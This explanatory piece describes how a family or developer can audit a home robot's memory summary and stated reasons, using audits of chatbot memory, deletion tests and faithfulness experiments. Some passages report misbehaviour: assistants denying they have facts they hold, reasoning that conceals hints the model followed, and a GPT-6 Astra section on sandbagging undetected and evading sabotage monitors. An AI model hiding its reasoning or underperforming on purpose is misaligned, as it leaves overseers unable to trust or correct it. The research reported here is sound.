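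OpenAI tested the new version itself. The Decoder reports success rates at recalling facts of 41.5% for the 2024 design, 67.9% for 2025 and 82.8% for 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On questions whose right answer changes over time, the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%, so the new version still failed about a quarter of the time.

These tests score ChatGPT's answers rather than its notes. A false note unrelated to the test questions wouldn't lower the score, though the user might still find it in the profile.

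Rewriting also makes notes harder to trace. Dash and colleagues could trace each older note to a single message, but a sentence in the new profile may draw on dozens of conversations, and the page users see is itself a summary of the memories that dreaming composed. If the page contains the words "enjoys quiet restaurants", the user may have said so once, or the program may have inferred it from several bookings.

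A note that has lost its source is also harder to correct. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a model can recover the right value after somebody points out an error. When the memory had kept the old value but dropped the information behind it, even a very capable model couldn't recover the right one, and models that answered anyway confidently gave a wrong value. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records as evidence and not rewriting notes after every interaction. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes a design that would suit a household. It keeps every message word for word with the speaker's name, and links each note to the messages it came from.

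### Checking a list line by line

Where such links exist, anyone with access to the sources can check a list like this:

1. **List the lines.** Split any line that makes several claims. "Ben takes tablets because work makes him anxious" makes three, one about the tablets, one about the anxiety and one about the connection between them. If there are hundreds of notes, pick some at random instead of starting at the top.
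2. **Ask for the source of each line.** The answer should include a date, a speaker and a conversation or image. The robot writes this answer too, and it may point to a conversation that never took place, so the answer only tells the checker where to look.
3. **Open the source.** Use the conversation history, a copy of the data or the developer's log, and read what came before and after the remark.
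4. **Mark the line** using the table below.
5. **Calculate the error rate**, with an interval to show how uncertain it is.

| Mark | What the checker finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The person said it or the robot observed it, and nothing later contradicts it | Keep the note |
| Inferred | The source makes the line plausible but doesn't state it | Ask the person, and replace the guess with what the robot heard or saw |
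| Outdated | The line was true once, but something later contradicts it | Correct it and add a date |
| About someone else | The fact belongs to another person | Remove it, then check other notes from the same conversation |
| No source found | Nothing in the available records matches | Treat it as unverified |

Suppose a family checks 50 randomly chosen notes. They mark 38 as supported, five as inferred, three as outdated and one as about someone else, and they find no source for the other three. They ask about the five inferred notes and learn that two are wrong. Together with the three outdated notes and the one about someone else, that makes six known errors, or 12%. Wilson's method, the formula used earlier for the ARMAR-7 person study, gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 24%. If the three notes without a source are also wrong, the rate is 18%, with an interval of about 10% to 31%. It's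 best to report both figures, because leaving out the untraceable notes would make a system that loses its sources look more accurate.

You can't learn much about a system by checking a short list of its notes. If all eight notes on a list are right, the interval for the error rate still runs from zero to about 32%. If you check 50 and all are right, the upper end falls to about 7%. Like the earlier calculation, these figures assume that errors are independent.

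### Lines 2 and 3

Suppose the robot cites a remark Ben made on Tuesday as the source for both "Ben takes blood-pressure tablets" and "Ben is anxious about work". The checker first plays the recording to make sure the voice is Ben's.

In the recording for line 2, Ben says "the blood-pressure tablets" but not who takes them. The checker marks the line as inferred and asks him. If he was collecting them for his mother, the mark changes to "about someone else". Deleting the line may then be better than correcting it to a note about his mother's medication, because she may not want her son's robot to store that. If Ben had said "my tablets", the line would be supported, though if the remark was a year old, the checker should still ask whether he takes them now.

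For line 3, the recording shows only that Ben said on Tuesday that he was dreading the office the next day. The checker should look for similar remarks on other days. If Ben said much the same every week for two months, "anxious about work" would fairly describe that period. If he said it only that once, the robot has recorded one bad evening as a trait. Either way, a dated note of what Ben said is better than a description of his character, because a later reader can see how much evidence there was.

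### Why Ben's agreement isn't enough

Ben knows whether he takes tablets, but he is a less reliable judge of general statements about his personality. People tend to accept vague descriptions as accurate and personal, especially flattering ones, which psychologists call the *Barnum effect*. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) describes Barnum statements as ones written broadly enough for most people to endorse. The effect also occurs when the descriptions appear to come from a computer. In an experiment reported in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), participants read made-up predictions about themselves, supposedly from an AI system, and found them more valid, personal, reliable and useful when they were positive.

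Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, showed how little information a chatbot needs to write a flattering description of someone. ChatGPT had only a few notes about him, mostly on his programming projects. When he asked it to tell him something he might not know about himself, it praised his "natural ability to create tools that are both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". When he compared the answer with the notes, he saw that it amounted to little more than saying he had mentioned some projects. He advises people to read all their stored notes before asking a question like that.

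Line 3 is unflattering but vague enough that almost anyone with a job would agree with it on some days. Reading it could also influence Ben. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, told the reporter who interviewed Del Rosario that chatbots build a story about a person and present it to them as fact, which could make the person's existing beliefs about themselves seem more real.

Ben might also reject a note that is right. He may have forgotten the remark, want to keep it from his family, or think that the robot couldn't have stored it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 chatbot users, some of whom believed that a chatbot's memory lasted only for a single conversation. Someone who believes that could easily dismiss a correct note from last month as made up.

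It helps to ask Ben about events instead of traits. If the checker asks "Did you say on Tuesday that you were dreading the office?", they can both compare his answer with the recording. With "Are you anxious about work?", it is easy for him to just agree. If the list contains many descriptions of his character, the checker can mix in a few that a robot wrote about someone in another household, without telling Ben which they are. If he accepts those just as readily, his agreement is poor evidence that the descriptions of him are right.

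## Finding what the summary leaves out

All the checks so far start from a statement in the summary, so they can't reveal what it omits. A family could verify all eight of the robot's statements without noticing that a ninth is missing. They also can't rely on what they remember asking it to store, because the software may write most notes unprompted, as ChatGPT did in the study by Dash and colleagues.

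A note that the summary leaves out can still affect what the robot does, and nobody will correct or delete it without knowing it exists. To find such a note, a checker needs something to compare the summary with. The evidence on how to do this comes from chatbots and a text-only simulation, so it is uncertain how well it applies to robots.

### What the makers claim to show

It helps to know first whether the maker claims that the summary is complete. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's isn't. It may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that the page doesn't display individually. ChatGPT also has a Sources feature, which appears below some replies and lists chats, files or emails that contributed to them. OpenAI says this list may not show every factor either, so a user could read the summary and every list of sources and still miss something.

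Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* makes the strongest claim: "Everything Claude remembers is listed under Topics." But "remembers" doesn't cover chat search, a separate feature with its own switch that lets Claude search a user's old chats on paid plans. A fact from last spring could therefore turn up in an answer without ever having been listed under Topics.

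Information missing from Claude's page may never have been stored. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics by default, and that it never saves government ID numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks. A checker who finds no health notes on the page should look at the setting for sensitive topics before concluding that the page leaves out stored notes.

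Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes the memory summary as a way to view, edit and delete "what Gemini Apps understands about you". This could mean everything or only the main points. Engadget describes the summary as a list of major details, which fits the narrower reading. Asking Gemini "What do you know about me?" can also bring up the summary, so that question isn't an independent check on it.

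A family can ask the maker of its robot whether the summary covers images, face templates and search indexes. The family should name each of these, because "everything the robot remembers" might mean only the written notes.

### An audit of five assistants

Outsiders can test a memory page by giving an assistant some facts and watching for them later. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika this way. They invented two people with 83 attributes each, from a birth date to a history of surgery. They chose rare but plausible values so that an assistant was unlikely to produce one by chance.

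Software then played these people in chats with the assistants. The whole audit took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026. In some conversations, the details came up during ordinary requests, such as help with an email. In others, the user pasted text containing the details and words like "remember".

The researchers then deleted the chat history but kept the stored memory, so that an assistant couldn't look up a fact in an old conversation. They searched for each attribute on the memory page, in the answer to a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and in the answers to a specific question about that attribute. The table shows how many of the 83 attributes they found after the ordinary conversations, calculated from the paper's percentages.

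| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Found by any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
| Average | 17 | 19 | 35 | 41 |

#### What the 20% gap means

Jarin and colleagues report that the memory page reveals about 20% less than the assistants store in total, and elsewhere that specific questions recover about 20% more than the page does. Their results show that both statements describe the same gap, which is the average share of all 83 attributes that specific questions recover minus the average share that the memory page reveals. The gap was 21.2 percentage points after the ordinary conversations and 25.5 after the pasted text.

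The gap is much larger as a share of what the assistants had stored. On average, the memory page showed about 17 of 41 stored attributes, so more than half were missing. The 20% figure therefore does not mean that a memory page is four-fifths complete.

Results also varied widely around the average. Gemini showed nothing, but the audit used free accounts, which may not have had a summary page. Engadget describes the summary as a feature for paying users in the United States. Copilot also showed nothing after ordinary conversations, though its page listed 33 attributes after the pasted text. The other three pages together showed 86 of 142 stored attributes, about 61%.

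Claude's memory page and the specific questions each turned up 21 attributes, so the paper reports a gap of zero. But all the methods together found 26, so five stored attributes were missing from the page. Anthropic's help page describes the memory page, including its older version, as displaying everything Claude remembers. The five missing attributes count against that description, unless the page changed during the audit. The researchers captured it only after they finished asking questions.

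SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates the new version to 25 August, after the audit, so these results don't test Anthropic's current claim.

The invented family asked its robot a general question. In the audit, general questions revealed fewer than half of the stored attributes on average, and only 5 of 26 on Claude. Specific questions revealed more on every assistant, so the family should next ask about health, money, visitors, daily routines and anything else it wants to know about, one subject at a time.

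Even the last column of the table is a minimum, because an assistant could have stored an attribute that none of the three methods revealed. The audit also covered only two invented people, so the exact figures could easily differ for a real user.

### "I don't know" and "I can't tell you"

When asked directly for the user's birth date, Copilot denied having it. It later gave the date in response to one of the researchers' adversarial prompts, which try to get at a fact indirectly or by applying pressure. Replika never disclosed health details in reply to specific questions while the chat history was available, but it always did when the researchers set it tasks that called for them. On average, plain specific questions brought out the right value more often than adversarial prompts, but each approach found some things the other missed.

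An assistant that declines to disclose a fact ("I can't tell you that") leaves open whether it has the fact. If it instead says "I have no record of that", it makes a claim about its records that may be false. An open refusal is more useful to someone looking for omissions because it shows where to look.

In *MEMARENA*, Zhang and Ma (2026) measured how often assistants withhold or disclose private facts. They simulated 50 people talking to one another over 15 days and gave each person an assistant with access only to what that person had seen or heard. Other people then questioned the assistant about private matters. In each run, the correct response was to withhold the fact for 73 requests and to disclose it for another 71. The researchers tested five language models that anyone can download, and tried five ways of supplying memories to each.

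The assistants withheld the protected fact in 4,202 of 5,475 responses to people who shouldn't have received it. They refused in only 0.7% of those 4,202, said they didn't know in 71.5%, and gave a wrong fact or an irrelevant answer in the rest.

The assistants mostly lacked the facts they withheld, and Zhang and Ma conclude that they withheld them for this reason and weren't applying permissions. When the researchers gave the models the relevant conversations directly, the models disclosed the protected fact 75–99% of the time, depending on the model. They still disclosed it 71–99% of the time when the request was marked as one to deny. With ordinary memory systems, they disclosed it at most 19% of the time, but they also rarely gave it to people who were entitled to it.

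This matters for completeness because the facts were usually still in the history. The researchers could inspect one of the memory systems, which searches by keyword. For 76.7% of the requests that should have been denied, its top ten results did not include the conversation with the answer. In those cases, "I don't know" was accurate for the text the model received, but the answer was still in the store. A visitor who asked the same thing in words that better matched the old conversation might well get the answer.

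Commercial assistants may refuse openly more often than these models. Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy in 27.5% of responses to Jarin and colleagues' adversarial prompts, but Replika did so in only 2.5%.

A checker who knows that a robot has heard a particular fact can read its answers roughly like this:

| Answer | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The fact itself | The robot kept it | See whether the summary includes it |
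| "I can't share that with you" | A rule may have blocked the answer | Have the person it concerns ask |
| "I have no record of that" | This search didn't find it | Ask in other words, in a new session |
| A different detail | The model guessed or confused two notes | Ask for the source |

Researchers with access to the model itself can sometimes look for a withheld fact in its activations, but a family can't do that.

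### Planting facts

To read the answers this way, the checker has to know what the robot has been told. A family can arrange this on a small scale by planting facts, which are distinctive invented details that can be traced if they appear later. Anna might mention near the robot that her first bicycle was called Marmalade, or leave a purple teapot on the bookshelf for an afternoon. The details should be harmless and too odd for the robot to guess. An invented allergy would be a bad choice because the robot might act on it or tell others.

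The family writes the details down on paper, out of the robot's sight, and asks about each one before planting it to check that the robot doesn't already produce it. The robot should hear some facts and see others, since these may end up in different parts of the store. The family should also introduce most of them without words like "remember". On Copilot, text containing such words raised the number of attributes on the memory page from 0 to 33, so a test that relied on them could make a summary look far more complete than it normally is.

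Suppose the family plants 20 facts and asks for a summary a week later, and the summary contains only 12. The family can't yet tell whether the robot left the other eight out of the summary or never stored them. If it never stored them, its memory has gaps, but the summary may still include everything it did store.

The family then asks a specific question about each of the 20 facts, without giving away the answer. For example, the robot might get 15 right, including five that weren't in the summary. Those five were in the store, but the summary omitted them. Of the five it got wrong, two were in the summary, so the robot can fail to find facts it has stored. The other three may be gone, or it may have failed to find them too.

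The robot has therefore kept at least 17 of the facts, and its summary included 12 of those 17, or about 71%. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, is about 47% to 87%. This is wide, but it still shows that the summary is unlikely to be nearly complete for facts like these. The summary could be more or less complete for real facts, particularly if the software treats health or money differently from bicycles and teapots.

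A planted fact can also come out when the system does a task other than answering questions. In a separate test, Jarin and colleagues had Gemini write and send emails, with its chat history and memory both available. Of the 83 attributes, 59 appeared in at least one email although nobody had mentioned them in that session. Gemini had shown none of them on a memory page. The family could look for planted details in a robot's shopping lists, reminders and messages as well as in its answers.

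### Estimating what nobody has found

With real notes, the family doesn't know the total, but it can make a rough estimate if it has two different ways of finding notes. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

Say the summary contains 12 items, specific questions bring out 15, and 10 items appear in both. The questions found 10 of the 12 items in the summary, or about 83%. If they found the same share of everything in the store, then 15 is 83% of the total, and

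total ≈ (12 × 15) / 10 = 18

The two methods together found 17 different items, so the estimate implies that about one more is waiting to be found.

The estimate is less reassuring than it would otherwise be because the two methods are rarely independent. The same language model writes the summary and answers the questions, perhaps with the same search software and privacy filter. If the store holds 30 notes and a filter keeps 12 of them out of anything the robot writes, both methods draw on the other 18, and the estimate stays at 18 however carefully the family asks. The estimate is too low whenever both methods tend to miss the same notes, so it's safest to treat it as a minimum.

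Comparing two methods works better when they have little in common, such as a summary and a developer's search of the files. On Gemini, comparing the memory page with the answer to "What do you know about me?" would be useless, since both lead to the same summary.

### Checking after deletion

People often look for omissions because they want something deleted. Deleting a line from the summary may not be enough. According to OpenAI, "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT reduces future references but doesn't change the original source. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any files or connected apps that contain the same information. Deleting a chat with Claude doesn't delete the notes made from it. Switching off Gemini's memory doesn't delete what it has already learned, according to Engadget.

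Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. Gemini had no option to delete all memories, so they could delete only the chats there. The figures below are the share of specific questions answered with the right value after the ordinary conversations. "Before" means they had deleted the chats but not yet the memories.

| Assistant | Before | After |
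|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |

Replika still gave the right value in 13.4% of its answers after deletion. A right answer could be luck when an attribute, such as relationship status, has only a few possible values. Asking a new account the same questions would show how often lucky guesses occur. But some of what ChatGPT disclosed, such as a history of ulcerative colitis, would be very hard to guess.

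Deletion brought Copilot's rate down to 1.9% after the pasted text, which had put 33 attributes on its memory page, but made almost no difference after the ordinary conversations, which had put nothing there. Perhaps the delete button clears what the page shows but misses what Copilot keeps elsewhere. If so, the notes missing from a summary are also the hardest to delete. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

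In the audit, facts were still retrievable 48 hours after deletion, but some could have disappeared later. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems and allows up to 30 days for some of them. A family should test soon after deletion and again once the maker's stated deletion period has passed.

#### How much silence proves

Suppose the family deletes a planted fact, then asks about it in 20 separate sessions, and it never reappears. If the robot still disclosed the fact at a true rate *p* per session, the chance of seeing nothing in 20 sessions would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

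*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. (This is a one-sided 95% bound.) To get the bound down to 5%, the family would need 59 sessions without a reappearance. The calculation also assumes that the sessions are independent, and asking the same question 20 times in one conversation wouldn't count.

The test means little if the robot seldom mentioned the fact before the deletion. A fact that it mentioned in one session out of ten would be absent from 20 sessions in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) even without any deletion. The family should therefore test with facts that the robot reliably mentioned beforehand.

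It should also vary the questions. Gemini's 0.0% in the table covers only specific questions. In the same test, adversarial prompts brought out the right value 2.9% of the time, and specific questions asked after the pasted text brought it out 7.9% of the time.

Even a perfect result would show only that the robot no longer discloses the fact. If human reviewers have seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the chat. No question to Gemini would reveal that copy. A robot could similarly retain the fact in a backup or a leftover index entry.

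### Lines 4 and 5

Line 4 on the invented robot's list reads "I keep no images of faces." To recognize a particular face, a robot needs a stored image or template to compare it with, such as ARMAR-7's headshots. If the family finds that the robot recognizes people by their faces, they can conclude that it stores face images or templates.

Anna and Ben could toss a coin before each trial to decide which of them enters the room, then have the robot name whoever comes in. They would stay silent and leave their phones elsewhere so that it couldn't identify them by voice or phone signal. If it gets ten in a row right, it is unlikely to be guessing, since guesses would all be correct in only about one in 1,024 attempts. It might still be relying on height or clothing, so they would repeat the test with their faces covered. If the robot then does no better than chance, it was using their faces and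 must have a reference for each of them.

Line 4 is then either false, because the references are images, or incomplete, because they are templates. The test can't show which, but a small portrait next to each name in the robot's phone app would suggest images. Without portraits, the family has to ask the maker. If the robot fails to recognize anyone, line 4 is still unconfirmed, because the robot may keep camera frames with faces in them without using them for recognition.

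To test line 5, "I have recorded nothing about visitors", the family needs a visitor who agrees to help. Clara comes for coffee and mentions five planted details near the robot, including that she is learning the viola da gamba. A few days later, Anna asks the robot about each one. If its answers include any of the details, line 5 is false.

Anna shouldn't only ask about "visitors". The robot may have filed Clara's remarks under Anna or "Anna's friend", so a search for notes about visitors would find nothing. Questions such as "Who has been talking about music lately?" or "Who was in the living room on Sunday afternoon?" might work better. If Anna asks for one detail in each of five sessions and the robot returns none of them, the same calculation as before gives an upper bound of about 45%, which is far too weak to support "nothing".

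Line 8 already casts doubt on line 5, so Anna can do a quicker check by asking the robot for its evidence that anybody came on Sunday. If the robot's log contains the time, picture or face score that it cites, line 5 is false and nobody needs to plant anything.

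## Testing whether stated reasons and intentions match what the robot does

Line 6 on the invented robot's list reads "I stayed in the hall because Ben asked for quiet." A recording can show whether Ben asked for quiet, and the robot's position log can show where it spent the evening, but neither can show whether it stayed because of his request or for some other reason.

### Why a plausible reason may not be the cause

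People also give reasons that had little to do with what they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible cause, which an outsider could do just as well.

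Language models have shown a similar effect. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models' written explanations never mentioned the order.

A robot's explanation can also be wrong because the software that plans its movements and the language model that explains them may be separate programs. If a chair blocked the living-room door and the planner passed on only "waiting in hall", the language model would have to guess why the robot was waiting, and Ben's request would be an obvious guess.

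### A counterfactual test of line 6

A *counterfactual test* of the reason compares what the robot does with and without Ben's request, keeping everything else the same. *Position* (2026) describes a version for language models, in which the tester changes the factors that were decisive according to the model's reasoning and checks whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. The family should also change something the robot didn't mention, in this case the chair.

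Suppose they run 80 short trials in random order, 20 for each combination:

| Ben asks for quiet | Chair blocks the door | Robot stays in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 19 of 20 |
| No | Yes | 18 of 20 |
| Yes | No | 5 of 20 |
| No | No | 3 of 20 |

The request raises the share of trials in which the robot stays from 90% to 95% when the chair is in place, and from 15% to 25% when the door is clear. Its average effect is 7.5 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −7 to +22. The chair's average effect is 72.5 points, with an interval from about 58 to 87. In these trials, the chair mostly determined whether the robot stayed and the request made little or no difference, so line 6 would be unfaithful.

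The family needs all four combinations because either of two causes can be enough to produce the same behaviour. If they had tested only with the chair in place, the request would have seemed irrelevant even if it always kept the robot in the hall when the door was clear, which the third row rules out.

The robot's memory can spoil the test. If the robot stored "Ben likes quiet" after an early trial, the request would still affect it in later trials when Ben said nothing. Each trial should start from the same copy of the memory, which probably requires the developer's help. Replaying the original evening from the logs, with the request removed, would avoid the problem.

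After each trial, the family should ask the robot why it stayed. If it cites a request from Ben on an evening when he didn't make one, that answer alone shows that the explanation is invented. They can also ask what would have made it leave the hall, then try that. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) ran a similar test on language models, asking them to make small edits to an input that would change their own answer. Larger models were much better at finding edits that worked.

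The test can identify the chair as the cause only if somebody thinks to vary it. If the real cause was a low battery, the family could vary the chair and the request all week without finding it. They would still learn that the request made little difference, which is enough to reject line 6.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

The best-known experiments on a model's *chain of thought* also change a factor and check whether the model mentions it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

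Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Five of the hints were short pieces of text, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. Young defines the faithfulness rate as

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

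The rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. A sixth hint moved the target answer to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, about 3% of the runs that used it, so the order of the options had little effect on these models.

The scoring method had a large effect on the results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different scoring criteria. On Young's own data, a second scoring method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. The 53.9% comes from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, while the method that gave 97.3% began with a keyword search, which would count a passing mention. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was scored.

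The least acknowledged hint was a false claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The model acknowledged this hint in its reasoning in only 35.5% of the cases where it switched answers. A robot's language model also reads claims about earlier conversations in its stored notes, so it may follow an old note without mentioning it, although Young didn't test memory systems.

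Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers, using a rougher keyword count. On average, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, but short answers might leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a resident who hears only the robot's reply will probably learn less about what caused it than someone who can read the robot's reasoning.

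*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced it. For example, a hint might lead the model to examine one option more closely, and the evidence it finds might then determine the answer.

### Using explanations to predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids hints because capable models increasingly ignore them, which leaves few cases to study. The paper argues that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar situation.

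In their test, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict how it will answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers calculate the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

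NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If Anna could predict the robot's behaviour 60% of the time without its reasons and 72% of the time with them, the NSG would be 0.12 / 0.40, or 30%. The NSG would be negative if the reasons made her predictions worse.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Every model's explanations helped on average, but 5–15% of them, depending on the model, misled all five predictors.

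Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across all five families tested, the replacements produced roughly 88–95% of the gain. The researchers take the remaining difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the benefit came from explanations another model could write, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson argued about people. A family could make the same comparison by asking a second assistant why the robot stayed in the hall. The robot's own explanation has added nothing if the second assistant's guess predicts the robot's behaviour equally well.

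### Reports that change with the wording

Some stated reasons refer to the robot's own condition, such as "I stopped because I was overloaded." Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports depend on the situation itself or just on the language around it. Four models had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt with a new error message. The models rated their own strain from 1 to 7 with each action.

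The models could also use a tool that was described as resetting their "internal processing state" to baseline but only returned a reassuring message. After using it, they rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, though the task was still impossible. Ratings also fell slightly after they used a neutrally worded tool. Subtracting that fall leaves a drop of 0.87, so most of the effect came from the tool's description. For GPT-5.1, the remaining difference could be due to chance, so the evidence is stronger for the other three models.

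When Szeider told the models to ignore the soothing language and report only on task outcomes, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still reported less strain after using the tool. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written whatever suited the description, or the description may have changed something inside them that they then reported correctly, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. To tell which is right, researchers would have to look inside the model or alter its internal state, as they do in *concept injection*. Under either interpretation, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going. A developer could run a similar check on a robot by showing it a meaningless "calibration complete" message and seeing whether it then reports more confidence in its reasons.

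### Reasoning text as a warning sign

Reasoning that doesn't fully explain a model's behaviour can still reveal problems. If a robot's reasoning reads "the chair is in the way, but Ben will prefer to hear that I was being considerate", a checker has strong evidence against line 6. Reasoning that mentions only Ben's request is much weaker evidence for line 6.

Young's figures give a rough idea of how much weaker. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced a model, and that models never mention hints that had no effect. If the reasoning mentions 70% of the hints that do have an effect, then reasoning with no mention lowers the chance to

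0.3 / (0.3 + 1) ≈ 0.23

or 23%. If you see only a final answer, which mentions about 29% of them by the keyword count, the chance falls only to about 42%. So it's worth asking for the reasoning, but a clean text doesn't rule out a hidden influence.

Developers already rely on this kind of evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running then.

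#### GPT-6 Astra

Reasoning may become less useful for this purpose as models change. *Monitorability* is how well a person or program can detect a model's behaviour, especially misbehaviour, from its reasoning and other visible evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding the decline "across most output token lengths", so it isn't confined to very short reasoning.

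In tests, largely ones in which OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. But if a model is harder to monitor, some of its apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that nobody noticed. In a later change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

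Astra isn't the only example. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, although it says the reasoning is still legible and informative. Most of these measurements come from the developers' own private tests, so outsiders can't easily repeat them or compare results across companies.

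None of this shows how a home robot behaves. But if an update replaces the robot's language model, the family should repeat the tests rather than assume that the new model's reasoning is as informative as the old one's.

### Robots that write before they move

Some robots use a model that writes out its reasoning before each movement. There is little evidence that this text causes the movement.

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Zawalski and colleagues trained a robot-arm model to write a plan, the next step and the positions of objects before it moved. When a person corrected a mistake in the text, the robot could continue from the corrected version and complete tasks it had failed before. Editing the text can therefore change the movement, but this doesn't show how closely the movement follows the text when nobody edits it.

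A later paper, *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), gives a reason for doubt. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues found that training a robot model to write reasoning improved its performance even when it skipped the writing during operation. At least some of the benefit therefore came from the training rather than from the text written before a movement.

A more direct test would keep the camera images the same and change one statement in the robot's reasoning, for example from "the door is blocked" to "the door is clear". If the robot then heads for the door, the statement affects its movement. If it stays put over many trials, the statement may have no effect. There seems to be no published test of this kind on the reasons a home robot gives its residents.

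Researchers have done similar tests on language models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning, observes what the model writes next, and finds that the text's influence depends on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and evidence that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. Staying in a hall is an easy task, so a robot might well settle on it before writing anything.

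Even if the text affects the movement, it may not fully explain it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes between studies of whether an answer depends on the reasoning and studies of whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. A robot could write "I should stay in the hall" and stay because of that sentence, without mentioning that a chair led it to write the sentence.

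### Explanations built from recorded causes

Developers can have the robot record causes as it acts, instead of asking a language model for a reason. Galeas, Tudela and colleagues (2025) did this with a care robot called Morphia in *Building a Self-Explanatory Social Robot*. Whenever something relevant happens, the software adds the event and its cause to a *causal log*. One row in their example records that the robot stopped following a therapist because it lost sight of him.

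When somebody asks "Why did you stop following me?", the software matches the question to a type of event, finds the latest event of that type and looks up its causes. A small language model then rewrites the result in friendlier language suited to the listener, such as a therapist or a resident.

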